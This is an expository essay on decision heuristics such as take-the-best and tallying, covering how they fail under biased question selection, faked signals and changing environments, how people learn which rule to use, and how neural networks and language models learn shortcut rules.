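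Gigerenzer makes a similar complaint about another experiment. Kahneman and Tversky told people that a description of a man had been drawn at random from a pool of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, but they had made it up to sound like an engineer. People mostly ignored these proportions when judging his profession, which would be a mistake if the description had really come from the pool. When Gigerenzer's group let people draw descriptions from a real urn, the mistake largely disappeared.

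Kahneman and Tversky replied in 1996 that random sampling doesn't always remove overconfidence. They cited a study by Dale Griffin and Tversky in which people compared randomly paired American states. Participants were overconfident about which state had the larger population, and more so about which had the higher high-school graduation rate. On graduation rates they were right about half the time, no better than chance, but were about two-thirds confident.

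Later work partly supports both sides. In 2000 Peter Juslin, Anders Winman and Henrik Olsson reviewed many such experiments and found that overconfidence was close to zero, on average, when researchers had sampled the questions, and clearly positive when they had selected them. Selection therefore accounts for much of the effect. But overconfidence can remain even with fair sampling when people believe in a worthless cue, as in the states experiment. The Berlin students who expected more accidents on roads with high speed limits had the same problem.

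Selected questions also reduce the accuracy of more complex methods, by an amount that depends on which pairs the selector favors. Suppose three independent cues always separate the options and have validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7. On random pairs, take-the-best is right 80% of the time and tallying 83%. If a quiz writer picks each pair in which the best cue misleads four times as often as each other pair, take-the-best falls to 50% and tallying to 70%. Tallying loses less because this selection doesn't change how often the other two cues are right. In the extreme case, as in the example with one broken weight, the selector chooses only close pairs that a particular rule gets wrong.

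### Displaced and forged signals

Animals also rely on simple rules, which can fail when the signal behind them moves. Newly hatched sea turtles leave the nest at night and crawl towards the brightest part of the low horizon. This is the sea on a dark beach, but it may be a car park on a beach with hotels, and turtles that crawl inland often die. Hatchlings also move away from tall dark shapes such as dunes, but a strong lamp can override this cue.

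*Simple heuristics and rules of thumb* (Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, 2005) describes how the biologist Niko Tinbergen laid a ring of fir cones around a digger wasp's burrow and shifted it while the wasp was away. This showed that the wasps use such objects as landmarks to find their way home. He also fooled hunting wasps with models on a thread. A wasp looking for bees first notices a smallish moving object, then approaches from downwind to smell it, and only then jumps on it. Wasps would fly up to sniff moving objects that looked nothing like a bee. This mistake did little harm because they smelled the object before jumping on it. But the same rule made them ignore a dead bee that smelled right and didn't move.

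Army ants can produce the false signal themselves. The workers are nearly blind and follow the scent of those ahead. If a group loses the main column, its leaders may run into the group's own trail and follow it. The ants then march in a circle, and each lap strengthens the scent. In 1921 the naturalist William Beebe described such a circle, which was about 1,200 feet round and took an ant some two and a half hours to complete. Thousands of ants on one path would normally be good evidence that it leads somewhere, but here they were all following one another.

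Animals that use several cues can do better. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, some species normally average conflicting directions, but when the conflict becomes too large they rely instead on large-scale spatial cues, which are the most constant in nature. This requires at least two independent cues, because a conflict can't arise with only one.

Some apparent failures of a rule come from an artificial test. In laboratory experiments, animals tend to choose a small amount of food soon over a larger amount later, even if waiting would bring them more food per minute. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer report an argument by David Stephens and Dick Anderson that the same preference serves an animal well when it decides how long to stay at a feeding place, because there the choice that is better in the short run is also better in the long run. Tinbergen's moving cones were artificial too, and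 wasps need no defence against them, but hotels are now part of the turtles' environment.

#### Sterelny's objection

The philosopher Kim Sterelny argued in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003) that fast-and-frugal rules suit problems in which nothing is trying to mislead the person, such as catching a ball or judging which of two German cities is larger. Predators, rivals and cheats send false signals, and they can mislead anyone who relies on a single cue by faking that cue. Sterelny thinks that animals facing such deception need to track important things by several cues.

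A simple rule can fail when only a few signals are fake, as fireflies show. Males of some species fly towards a female's answering flash, and females of the genus *Photuris* imitate the answer and eat the males that come. Suppose that being eaten is 50 times as bad as finding a mate is good. Flying to every flash is then worthwhile only if fewer than one in 51 is a trap. If the male also checks a second cue, which exposes 90% of the traps but makes him reject 10% of real females, the rule is worthwhile until about 15% of flashes are traps.

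Hutchinson and Gigerenzer's example of wading birds in flocks supports Sterelny's point about the danger of relying on a single cue. If a bird has 20 neighbours, each with a 1% chance of a false start in a given minute, and it takes off whenever one of them does, it will flee needlessly in 18% of minutes. If it waits until two have taken off, which is still a simple rule, the figure is 1.7%. Modelling suggests that the two-neighbour rule works well except in small flocks, and there is some evidence that real birds use it.

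The gaze heuristic is another partial answer to Sterelny's objection. A hawk that keeps correcting its course can follow a duck that dodges, because the duck can't fake its position. Fame is much easier to fake, as Benetton's advertisements showed, so the recognition heuristic is more vulnerable to the objection.

### Whether simplicity protects

Richard Bookstaber and Joseph Langsam argued in 1985 that coarse rules, which respond to little and vary little, are a sensible defence against unforeseen events. A finely tuned rule is best in the environment it was tuned for. According to Hutchinson and Gigerenzer, Bookstaber and Langsam conclude that biologists who leave many uncertainties out of their models make complex rules look better than they are. Hutchinson and Gigerenzer admit that simulations of heuristics can have the same fault, which is one reason their group uses real data.

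Tallying can be less accurate than following the best cue while cue validities stay the same, but more accurate after they change. Suppose again that three independent cues always distinguish between the options, now with validities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6. A person who tallies is right 79% of the time, and one who follows the best cue is right 90% of the time. If the first and third cues then swap validities, the tallier is still right 79% of the time, but a person who keeps following the first cue is right only 60% of the time. Someone using a linear rule with the old weights also falls to 60%, because the first weight still outweighs the other two combined. Tallying is 11 points less accurate before the change and 19 points more accurate after it, so it is more accurate overall if the changed validities hold more than 36% of the time.

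Following one cue is at least as simple as tallying, but it gave no protection here, so simplicity in general can't be what helps. Castle makes the same point about forecasting. One of the simplest forecasting models predicts that a figure will always return to its old average, and it is generally useless for figures whose level shifts. In Castle's view, a method's success depends on how fast it adapts, and a complex method can adapt quickly too.

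The record of forecasting contests is mixed. Katsikopoulos and colleagues cite a review of 97 comparisons in which complex methods had errors 27% larger on average than simple ones. They also cite a study by William Sherden, in which economists forecast stable quantities such as government spending better than simple rules did, but volatile ones such as interest rates worse. Castle, however, notes that a highly complex method won M4, a large forecasting competition. Simple methods seem to have an advantage in volatile conditions, but the flu contests show that it depends on which method they are compared with.

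A rule that adapts to experience can still fail without warning. Gigerenzer uses the story of a turkey to criticise Bayesian updating in an uncertain world. A farmer feeds the turkey every day, so the turkey grows more confident each day that it will be fed the next. After 100 days, a standard Bayesian calculation with a uniform prior puts the chance at 101/102, or about 99%. The next day is the day before Thanksgiving, and the farmer kills the turkey. But a turkey that simply expected tomorrow to be like today would make the same mistake. To avoid it, the turkey would need a different kind of information, such as what happened to last year's turkeys.

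People who learn quickly whether they were right can notice a change in the environment whatever rule they use, even one that ignores cues. When the validity of the best cue falls from 0.9 to 0.6, a person who follows it and sees the outcomes needs only about a dozen cases to have a good chance of noticing. Forecasters who repeat last week's flu figure hardly need to notice the change, because they use each outcome as their next forecast.

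Without feedback, a person can detect the change only from the cues themselves, and someone who stops at the first cue doesn't see the others. In the example, both weaker cues oppose the best one in 18% of cases before the change. If the best cue's validity falls to 0.6, they oppose it in 24% of cases, and if it falls to 0.1, they oppose it in 34%. A person who checks all three cues would need about 340 cases to have a good chance of detecting the smaller fall and about 50 to detect the larger one.

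People are almost as badly off when feedback is slow or rare. In 1984 the historian Allan Lichtman settled on a rule that predicts American presidential elections by counting how many of 13 statements about the governing party are false. Katsikopoulos and colleagues credit it with predicting every election correctly from 1984 to 2016, including Donald Trump's first victory, which most poll-based forecasts missed. In 2024 Lichtman used it to predict that Kamala Harris would win, but she lost. One failure isn't enough to tell whether the electorate has changed or the rule's earlier successes were luck, and there is only one new election every four years.

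As a compromise, a person could use the frugal rule most of the time and look up every cue in one decision out of 20. If the rule needs three look-ups on average and there are nine cues, this raises the average only to 3.3. But detecting even a reversal of the best cue requires 50 full checks, which at this rate would take 1,000 decisions.

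## How people choose a heuristic and when they keep the wrong one

Someone who notices that a rule has stopped working still has to find a better one. Gigerenzer calls the set of heuristics available to a person the adaptive toolbox. On his account, people do well because they have several simple rules and use each where it fits, so much of their success depends on how they choose. Memory may rule out some heuristics, and experience of what has worked may favour one of the rest.

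### What memory allows

Suppose a person has to say which of two cities is larger. If they have heard of only one, they can choose the one they recognize, but they have no facts about the other to compare. If they have heard of both and know nothing else, they can choose the name that comes to mind faster, which researchers call the fluency heuristic. If they can recall facts about both, they can use take-the-best or tallying.

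A rule's cognitive niche, a term used by Julian Marewski and Lael Schooler, is the range of cases in which a person can apply it. In a dissertation, Marewski (2010) hypothesized that the niches of different rules don't overlap, in which case what people remember mostly determines which rule they use. In *The Cognitive Niches of Knowledge-Based Decision Strategies*, Link and Marewski estimated niches by counting how often names and facts appear on the internet, alone and together. From these counts they predicted how likely people are to recall a fact and how long it takes them, then simulated when a person could apply each rule.

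But what people remember doesn't fully determine which heuristic they use. Someone who remembers a lot about both cities can use take-the-best, tallying or a linear rule, and so can someone reading the facts off a page.

### Learning from payoffs

Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, proposed that people choose among rules according to what each has earned them. SSL stands for strategy selection learning. Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, sets out the formulas. A person has an expectancy q for every rule they know, and uses rule i with probability

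p(i) = q(i) / (sum of the expectancies of all the rules).

Before the first decision, q(i) = r × w × β(i). Here r is the payoff for a right answer, β(i) is the person's initial preference for rule i (the preferences add up to 1), and w sets how much these preferences count against later experience. After each decision, the person updates the rule they used:

new q(i) = old q(i) + payoff.

The other expectancies stay as they were.

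Rieskamp fitted the theory to an experiment that Ben Newell, Nicola Weston and David Shanks published in 2003. The 24 participants repeatedly predicted which of two companies' shares would do better. A right answer earned 7 pence, and each of the six cues cost a penny. The average estimates were 18 for w, 0.41 for the initial preference for take-the-best and 0.59 for the linear rule. The expectancies therefore start at 7 × 18 × 0.41 = 51.7 and 7 × 18 × 0.59 = 74.3. The table shows how they change over five invented decisions.

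| Decision | Rule and cues bought | Payoff in pence | q, take-the-best | q, linear rule | Chance of take-the-best next time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 51.7 | 74.3 | 41% |
| 1 | Linear, six cues, right | +1 | 51.7 | 75.3 | 41% |
| 2 | Take-the-best, two cues, right | +5 | 56.7 | 75.3 | 43% |
| 3 | Linear, six cues, wrong | −6 | 56.7 | 69.3 | 45% |
| 4 | Take-the-best, two cues, wrong | −2 | 54.7 | 69.3 | 44% |
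| 5 | Take-the-best, one cue, right | +6 | 60.7 | 69.3 | 47% |

This kind of learning is slow. Suppose both rules are right 75% of the time, and the person buys six cues for the linear rule and two for take-the-best. On average, the linear rule loses 0.75 pence per decision and take-the-best earns 3.25 pence. By the formula, the person is equally likely to use either rule after about 12 decisions, but needs about 80 to reach the point of using take-the-best four times out of five.

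The participants also learned gradually. At first the linear rule predicted their choices better, but by the end take-the-best did. If people had weighed costs against benefits beforehand, most should have started with a frugal rule, because buying all six cues earns at most a penny per decision, while guessing earns 3.5 pence on average. Early in the experiment they learned even more slowly than the theory predicts, which Rieskamp attributes to their having to learn the cue order as well.

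The theory gives each rule a single expectancy for all cases, which is a problem in a slightly irregular environment. If take-the-best succeeds on 98% of cases and fails badly on the rest, its expectancy reflects its average performance. A person who learned only in this way would never discover that the exceptions need a different rule.

### How many people use take-the-best

In 2000 Arndt Bröder tested take-the-best with a game in which people buy cues about two invented companies and then choose a share. He classified 65% of participants as using take-the-best when cues were expensive, and about 15% when they were cheap or free. However, he had told participants how valid the cues were and let them buy cues only in order of validity, which strongly encouraged them to use the rule.

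In *Take the Best or Look at the Rest?*, Newell and Shanks let people buy four cues in any order, at a penny each. The table shows how often participants kept buying after finding a cue that distinguished the two companies, which someone using take-the-best would never do.

| Condition | Participants | Decisions with unnecessary buying | People who did this on under 20% of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
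| Right answer pays 10 pence | 8 | 64% | 1 |
| Right answer pays 5 pence | 8 | 15% | 4 |
| 5 pence, and people know the cue order | 12 | 44% | 4 |
| 5 pence, known cue order, no luck in the outcome | 24 | 25% | 13 |

(For the second row, Newell and Shanks write that six people met the limit, but their individual records show four. The last row leaves out two people who mostly guessed.)

In the last condition, a person who bought cues only until one separated the companies could earn at most about £3.50 over 120 decisions. Buying one more cue each time would cut this to £2.49, and buying all four would cut it to £1.20. Guessing without buying any cues would earn £3.00. Two participants were each right 91.6% of the time, but the one who bought every cue earned £0.75, while the one who always stopped at the first useful cue earned £3.47. Across the two experiments in which people knew the cue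 order, those who followed take-the-best earned £3.11 on average and got 81% of answers correct. The others bought more information and got 83% correct, but earned only £1.92 on average.

The last experiment also included eight pairs that take-the-best gets wrong, such as a company favoured only by the best cue against one favoured by the other three. Eleven of the 24 participants got all eight wrong when they bought the cues one at a time. Only two got all eight wrong when they saw the same pairs on paper with every cue filled in. People who stop early when information costs money may use all of it when it is free.

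Newell and Shanks think the people who kept buying cues wanted more evidence before committing to a choice. Some participants complained that a company with every cue in its favour occasionally lost. In one of Newell, Weston and Shanks's experiments, 38% of participants kept buying a worthless cue.

*Challenging some common beliefs* (Bröder and Newell, 2008) reviews both laboratories' work and concludes that most people prefer at first to see all the information and have to learn what they can ignore. They do learn, and across 11 conditions of Bröder's game, the share of people using take-the-best rose with how well it paid relative to a linear rule (correlation 0.83). In every condition, however, some people used the worse rule.

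The review also casts doubt on the idea that people choose simple rules because complex ones are hard to carry out. In one experiment where take-the-best had a slightly higher payoff, 60% of participants used it. Only 26% did so when they also had to count how often the digit nine appeared in a stream of numbers, and most of the others weighed several cues even while counting. In other experiments where take-the-best had the higher payoff, its users scored slightly higher on an intelligence test. Bröder and Newell infer that the difficulty lies in working out which rule has the higher payoff, not in following it.

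This holds for small problems on a screen, with up to three options and six cues. When people had to recall facts about suspects in an invented crime, mental load made them use take-the-best more. They also took longer to answer when they had to recall more cues before finding one that separated the suspects. People are thus most likely to use the rule in the memory tasks Gigerenzer designed it for.

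### Letting software look for the rule

Researchers usually test the few rules they already have in mind. *Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoCog, a system that searches for new ones. Agents based on a large language model take two competing theories, written as computer programs, and design an experiment for which the theories predict different choices. The system recruits people online, compares their choices with each theory's predictions, rewrites the weaker theory and repeats the cycle.

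The researchers started it with take-the-best and the linear rule. The participants chose between two products, using yes/no ratings from experts whose reliability they knew. After ten experiments with 250 people, the best theory was a linear rule whose weights are the cue validities raised to some power, which differs from person to person. For cues with validities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, the weights would be:

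| Power | Weights | Equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | Tallying |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | Linear rule |
| 5 | 0.59, 0.33, 0.17, 0.08 | Take-the-best |

The weights for a power of 5 are noncompensatory.

Jagadish and colleagues then tested the theory on an older data set with these same four validities. For each pair of options, they compared the predicted share of people choosing one option with the actual share. The average squared error was 0.038 for the new theory, 0.054 for the linear rule, 0.076 for take-the-best and 0.078 for tallying.

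AutoCog also produced a theory closer to Gigerenzer's, in which people switch at random between take-the-best and a weighted rule. Its error on the ten experiments was five times that of the single adjustable rule (0.048 against 0.0097). This is good evidence against a toolbox for choices of this kind. But the participants saw every rating without paying, a condition in which Bröder also found few users of take-the-best, and the system scored theories on a group's pooled choices. The result is weaker evidence about people who have to pay for each cue or recall it.

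When the ratings were whole numbers instead of yes or no, the system found that people cared more about a step from 0 to 1 than about a step from 4 to 5, which none of the three standard rules predicts. In a new preregistered experiment, participants chose between two equal-sized advantages, one at the low end of the scale and one at the high end, and picked the one at the low end 58% of the time.

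### Keeping a rule after the payoffs change

In 2006 Bröder and Stefanie Schiffer studied what people do when the best rule changes. Their participants chose among three companies using four cues, and each cue value they bought reduced their gain by 4%. In one version of the game, take-the-best earned more, and in the other, a linear rule did. After 80 decisions, half of the participants moved to the other version, which was new to them, and half of that group got a hint that something had changed.

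Rieskamp reanalysed the data by deciding whether take-the-best or a linear rule fitted each person's last 80 decisions better.

| Better rule in the first 80 decisions | Better rule in the last 80 | People using the better rule in the last 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | Take-the-best | 77% |
| Linear rule | Linear rule | 70% |
| Take-the-best | Linear rule | 27% |
| Linear rule | Take-the-best | 65% |

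By this count, nearly three quarters of those who had learned that one cue was enough kept using one cue after that had become the worse rule. Bröder and Schiffer had tried more kinds of weighted rule and found that people who had learned to weigh the cues were slower to change. Which group seems more stubborn therefore depends on the rules the researcher tries to fit. It is safer to conclude only that many people keep a rule for dozens of decisions after it stops being the best one.

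Neither the hint nor a move to a similar task helped much. Participants sped up after the first 10 or 20 decisions and did not slow down after the change, even if they had received the hint. Bröder and Newell think people choose a rule deliberately at the start and then follow it out of habit. Rieskamp argues that his theory explains the same behaviour without a separate habit mode. In his theory, someone who nearly always uses take-the-best hardly ever tries the linear rule, so they don't see that it now earns more. Take-the-best has also built up a large expectancy that the linear rule has to overtake.

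On average, people began to move away from take-the-best in larger numbers about 40 decisions after the change, but take-the-best still described their choices better than the linear rule after 80. Rieskamp's theory predicts an even slower shift, with the linear rule becoming the more likely choice only after about 100 more decisions. The theory fits the group better if people gradually forget, so that a past payoff loses 7% of its weight with every decision. For 90 of the 120 participants, though, adding forgetting improved the predictions too little to justify the extra parameter.

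Rieskamp assumed in the simulation that after the change take-the-best lost 25 points per decision on average and the linear rule gained 25. At those rates, a person who kept using take-the-best for all 80 decisions would lose 2,000 points, while one who switched immediately would gain 2,000. In other versions of the game, the better rule earned only about 10% more.

A small difference in earnings between two rules can cost a person more in the long run than a large one, because the person takes so long to correct the mistake. Suppose someone's expectancies are 300 for the old rule and 50 for the new one, which now earns 3 pence per decision. The table shows the average result of Rieskamp's formula without forgetting.

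| Old rule's payoff after the change | Decisions until both rules are equally likely | Loss from using the old rule until then |
|---|---|---|
| −2 pence | about 110 | £3.80 |
| +2 pence | about 8,800 | £52.50 |

If the old rule loses money, its expectancy shrinks with each use. If it still earns something, its expectancy keeps growing, and the person sees no reason to try another. Forgetting makes switching much faster. If expectancies decay by 7% per decision, the person in the second row would need only about 90 decisions to switch.

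### Whether any choice could refute the theory

Newell and Shanks found no conditions under which nearly everybody used take-the-best, and people in the same game often used different rules. These findings fit poorly with a theory in which the environment determines the rule. Exploring Economics, an online teaching platform, reports a related criticism that almost any behaviour counts as fast and frugal unless researchers can predict which heuristic people will use.

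Gigerenzer's side answers that researchers should test individuals and compare heuristics with rival models. Gigerenzer and Brighton argue that such tests have shown people using heuristics adaptively. The correlation of 0.83 in Bröder's game supports this claim.

Sorting people by their best-fitting rule is a weak test on its own. If a researcher counts someone as using a rule when at least seven of eight telling choices agree with it, a person who chooses by tossing a coin will meet this standard for a given rule 3.5% of the time. With ten rules that make unrelated predictions, the coin-tosser will fit at least one about 30% of the time. A theory that states in advance which rule people will pick, and when they will drop it, is much easier to refute. Rieskamp's theory makes such predictions, and the one about how fast people adapt after a change was wrong.

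Bröder and Newell describe a rival to the toolbox account, in which a person uses a single process, gathering evidence until it favours one option by a large enough margin. Suppose three cues have validities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.7, and the person measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds, which gives 1.39, 0.85 and 0.85. Someone who needs a margin of 1 stops after the first cue, as with take-the-best, while someone who needs 2 has to see at least two cues that agree. An apparent change of rule could therefore be a change in this margin. Bröder and Newell are optimistic about such models because they have done well in other areas of psychology, but they accept that existing data can't separate the two accounts.

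### Where the cue order comes from

In 2008 Michael Dougherty, Ana Franco-Watkins and Rick Thomas objected that people can't use take-the-best unless their memory holds the cue order. They argued that this would require automatically counting how often each cue had been right. Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Goldstein replied that only a few heuristics need an order, and that people can get one from evolution, other people or their own experience without counting everything.

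One of Newell and Shanks's experiments suggests that learning the order of cues is hard. After 60 practice decisions with four cues, only one participant in 16 both rated the cues in the right order and bought them in that order. The validities ran only from 0.69 to 0.80, which made the task difficult, and most people followed the order when the researchers told them what it was. Anja Dieckmann and Peter Todd found in 2004 that a simple running tally of each cue's right and wrong answers works fairly well. Since take-the-best also tolerates a partly wrong order, the objection shows that the theory is incomplete, not that it is false. Dougherty later joined Marewski in calling for closer ties between the recognition heuristic and research on memory (Tomlinson, Marewski and Dougherty, 2023).

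People may also learn a different order from the one take-the-best needs. In 2004 Newell, Shanks and two colleagues found that practised participants searched by a cue's success, which depends on its validity v and on d, the share of pairs it separates:

success = v × d + ½ × (1 − d).

A cue's success is how often a person would be right if they used only that cue and guessed whenever it didn't help. For the German cities, the national capital cue has a validity of 1 but separates only 2% of pairs, so its success is 0.51. Ranking the cues by success instead of validity moves it from first place to eighth out of nine. The university cue, with a success of 0.61, moves from seventh place to near the top.

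Searching by success suits a person who wants to look up few cues, but it removes take-the-best's protection against known exceptions. A rare but reliable cue, such as a broken leg, comes near the end of the search order, and the person would usually stop before reaching it.

### Whether a toolbox can be fitted to its environment

Gigerenzer argues that people can't optimise because the calculations are often impossible, as with finding the shortest route through 61 towns. In 2018 Maria Otworowska and colleagues applied the same argument to the toolbox of heuristics. They proved that finding a set of heuristics, and a way of choosing among them, that leads to good enough decisions in a given environment is intractable in general, meaning that the work needed grows explosively with the size of the environment.

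The number of possible cue orders illustrates such growth. Ten cues have 3.6 million orders, and a computer that checked a billion a second would finish almost at once. With 20 cues it would need 77 years. A problem with many possibilities can still be tractable. A card player, for example, can sort a hand without trying every order. But the proof shows that no such shortcut can fit a toolbox in every environment, unless a belief that nearly all computer scientists hold is false.

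The result applies to evolution and learning as much as to deliberate thought, because any process that reliably produced a well-fitted toolbox would have solved the same problem. Patricia Rich and colleagues extended the argument in 2021. They found that even guaranteeing minimal success takes astronomical resources, and that several plausible extra assumptions don't remove the difficulty.

A defender can answer that people don't need a guarantee. Bröder's participants picked the better of a few familiar rules within 80 decisions, a far smaller problem than filling a toolbox of heuristics for life. This is a fair reply, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that human heuristics generally fit the environments in which people use them. Defending that claim requires explaining why heuristics are easy to fit to real environments.

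*Ecological rationality and economics* (Ortmann and Spiliopoulos, 2023) describes research into how environments get their structure, which may help with this. Timothy Pleskac and Ralph Hertwig pointed out in 2014 that large rewards tend to be unlikely, whether in lotteries, horse races or submissions to academic journals, and that people use the size of a reward to judge their chances. In betting markets, competition pushes prices towards those of a fair bet. A person who has learned this one regularity can apply it in many new situations without searching for a new rule each time. It will mislead them when competition has not brought the price close to that of a fair bet, as with a rare bargain that is as good as it looks.

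## Shortcuts in AI systems

Training a neural network is another way of fitting decision rules to an environment. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, which training changes gradually until the program gives mostly right answers on a collection of examples. Anyone can read the five steps of take-the-best and work out in advance which pairs it will get wrong, such as (1, 0, 0) against (0, 1, 1) in the example with one broken weight. Nobody writes down the rule a network learns, so researchers have to find it afterwards by trying unusual cases or examining the numbers inside.

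Neural networks often learn shortcuts. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change. Many heuristics also fail when conditions change, but a manager who follows the nine-month rule knows that it ignores everything except the date of the last purchase, while people who use a network with a shortcut usually believe that it has learned what they meant to teach it.

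### How training produces a shortcut

Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than guessing, because it had learned to tell them apart by position rather than appearance.

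At least three rules give the right answer on every training picture. A network could use shape, position, or the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller than the stars. Training corrects a network only when its answers are wrong or uncertain, so a network that already classifies every picture confidently by position has no reason to switch to shape. The network's design also matters, because a network that processes every part of a picture in the same way could not have used position here.

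A network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays did well at the hospitals that had supplied its training scans but surprisingly badly at new ones. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and based its predictions partly on how common pneumonia was there.

An invented example shows why training favours the token that identifies the hospital. Suppose that two hospitals each supply 1,000 scans, and that 90% of the scans from one and 10% from the other show pneumonia. A network that reads only the token is right on 90% of the scans, while one that reads only the lungs is right on 85%. If the two signs are independent, a network that used both would give the same yes-or-no answers as the token alone, because odds of 9 to 1 outweigh odds of 5.7 to 1. Reading the lungs would only make its confidence more accurate. The token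 outweighs the lungs here as the first cue outweighs the others under noncompensatory weights, but it is no help in diagnosing scans from a third hospital.

Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove shortcuts, because a larger collection usually contains the same regularity. Animals take shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences, until researchers discovered that the rats were smelling the paint. People also use context, and recognise an object faster where they expect to see it, but they lose much less accuracy than networks do when the context is missing.

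### Arithmetic from many small rules

Language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn by predicting the next piece of text in a huge collection of writing. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) investigated whether such a model works out 226 − 68 by following a general procedure, as a child does with column subtraction, or by recalling a memorised answer. They studied four models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, and had each one answer without written working.

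To find the parts that matter, they ran a model on one sum, replaced the output of a single part with its output on a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. The important parts made up a circuit that accounted for 96% of the model's performance on arithmetic. Within the later half of the model, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5% of them, were enough. (A neuron here is a unit that computes one number.)

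Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern. One was active for subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others were active when the first number was even or fell within a certain range. The researchers could sort 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. They call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

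In a simplified example of how such rules can produce an exact answer, one neuron supports results from 150 to 180, another supports results that end in 8, and a third supports results from 140 to 165. Only 158, the right answer to 226 − 68, gets support from all three. If the third neuron responds weakly to this problem, 158 has only slightly more support than 168 and 178, and a little stray support for one of those could change the answer.

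The model's actual mistakes are consistent with this account. When it got a sum wrong, its neurons gave the right answer slightly less total support than when it got a sum right. Nikankin and colleagues first suspected that too few neurons matched the sums it got wrong, but those sums had more matching neurons on average.

Disabling neurons showed that the model depends on them. When the researchers disabled every neuron of one type, accuracy on the sums that fit that type fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, while accuracy on other sums fell less. Accuracy on the matching sums did not fall to zero because each sum fits several types. In Pythia-6.9B, a model whose developers published copies saved during training, disabling the 25 neurons per layer that best matched a sum brought accuracy close to zero at every training stage the researchers examined. The small rules built up gradually,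 and the researchers found no sign that the rules had replaced an earlier, different method.

These rules are simple, but the model as a whole is not frugal. Take-the-best required looking up an average of 2.4 cues in the 20 data sets, while thousands of neurons can contribute to one of the model's answers. The nearest human strategy is a weighted tally of a very large number of weak cues.

The study has two limits. The researchers could recognise only the types of rule they had thought of, and the models read any number up to about 1,000 as a single symbol, so they lacked the separate digits that column subtraction requires. Nikankin and colleagues suggested that better mathematics might need fundamental changes to training and design. Language models have since become far stronger at mathematics, in large part by writing out their working, so a bag of small rules limits a model's immediate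 answers more than what it can do in several steps.

### Networks that arrive at one-reason rules and tallying

Binz, Gershman and colleagues (2022), in *Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference*, asked when a network will learn rules like Gigerenzer's without having them built in. They trained networks on many small paired-comparison problems. Each problem had its own randomly drawn cue weights and lasted for ten comparisons, according to *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), which reuses the set-up. A network therefore couldn't memorise one set of weights and had to learn to infer new ones from a few cases. The researchers also limited each network's capacity by controlling how many bits it takes to describe the network, according to *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023).

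The strategy that emerged depended on the network's prior information about the cues. When this information was their order of importance, the network based its decision on the most important cue. When the information was that every cue pointed towards a higher criterion value, it weighted the cues equally. With neither piece of information, it gave each cue its own weight. The equal weighting agrees with the Bayesian analysis by Parpart and colleagues, in which tallying also assumes that the cue directions are known.

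Binz and colleagues then tested people in the same three situations. The vast majority used a heuristic whenever it was the best strategy for someone with limited capacity. This may explain some of the conflicting results on take-the-best, since earlier experimenters differed in what they told participants about the cues.

In *Meta-learning ecological priors from large language models explains human learning*, Jagadish, Thalmann and colleagues (2025) changed the source of the training problems by using a language model, Claude 2, to generate realistic ones. The model first generated names for the cues and the quantity to predict, then generated the figures. They produced about 7,000 problems for each of the three situations and put no particular limit on the capacity of the networks they trained.

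The Gini coefficient measured how unequal a network's cue weights were, which indicated the strategy the network used. The coefficient is 0 when all the weights are equal and rises towards 1 as a single cue dominates.

| What the training problems had in common | Gini coefficient | Strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Cues in order of importance | 0.34 | Mostly one cue |
| Cues that all point the same way | 0.07 | Nearly equal weights |
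| Neither | 0.18 | Different weights for each cue |

With four cues, weights of 0.5, 0.25, 0.15 and 0.1 would give a coefficient of about 0.33. So the networks in the first row relied heavily on one cue but still used the others, which a person using take-the-best would ignore.

These networks reached the same strategies as those of Binz and colleagues without a deliberate limit on capacity. This suggests that some knowledge of the problems' structure can be enough to produce a heuristic, even without a need to save effort. But the researchers had asked Claude 2 for problems with ranked cues, or with cues that all point the same way, so the experiment can't be used to estimate how often real problems have these structures, as Şimşek tried to do.

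Jagadish and colleagues also compared their networks with people in 15 experiments on learning and decision making. In two experiments on paired comparison, the network best described an estimated 73% of participants with two cues and 63% with four, ahead of a one-cue rule and equal weights. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the participants had learned nothing beforehand about the order or direction of the cues. Binz and colleagues' theory predicts that people in that situation will weigh the cues, so the two simple rules were likely to fit worse.

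In the experiments on learning how one quantity depends on another, the network made larger errors on relationships that were rare in its training. About 75% of the relationships that Claude 2 generated for the training were straight lines, and most of these rose. After training, the network had an average squared error of 0.53 on rising lines and 0.93 on falling ones. People also learn rising lines more easily, perhaps for the same reason.

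### Changing a familiar problem

Researchers test for shortcuts by changing something in a problem that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether accuracy falls. They can't detect a shortcut using only familiar problems, because on those it gives the same answers as the intended rule.

In 2024 Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested language models on altered school mathematics problems. Changing the names and numbers lowered the models' scores somewhat, and adding an irrelevant remark lowered them much more. In one problem, a boy picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but some models subtracted the five. Irrelevant remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65 percentage points, and by about 17 in o1-preview, a model that OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

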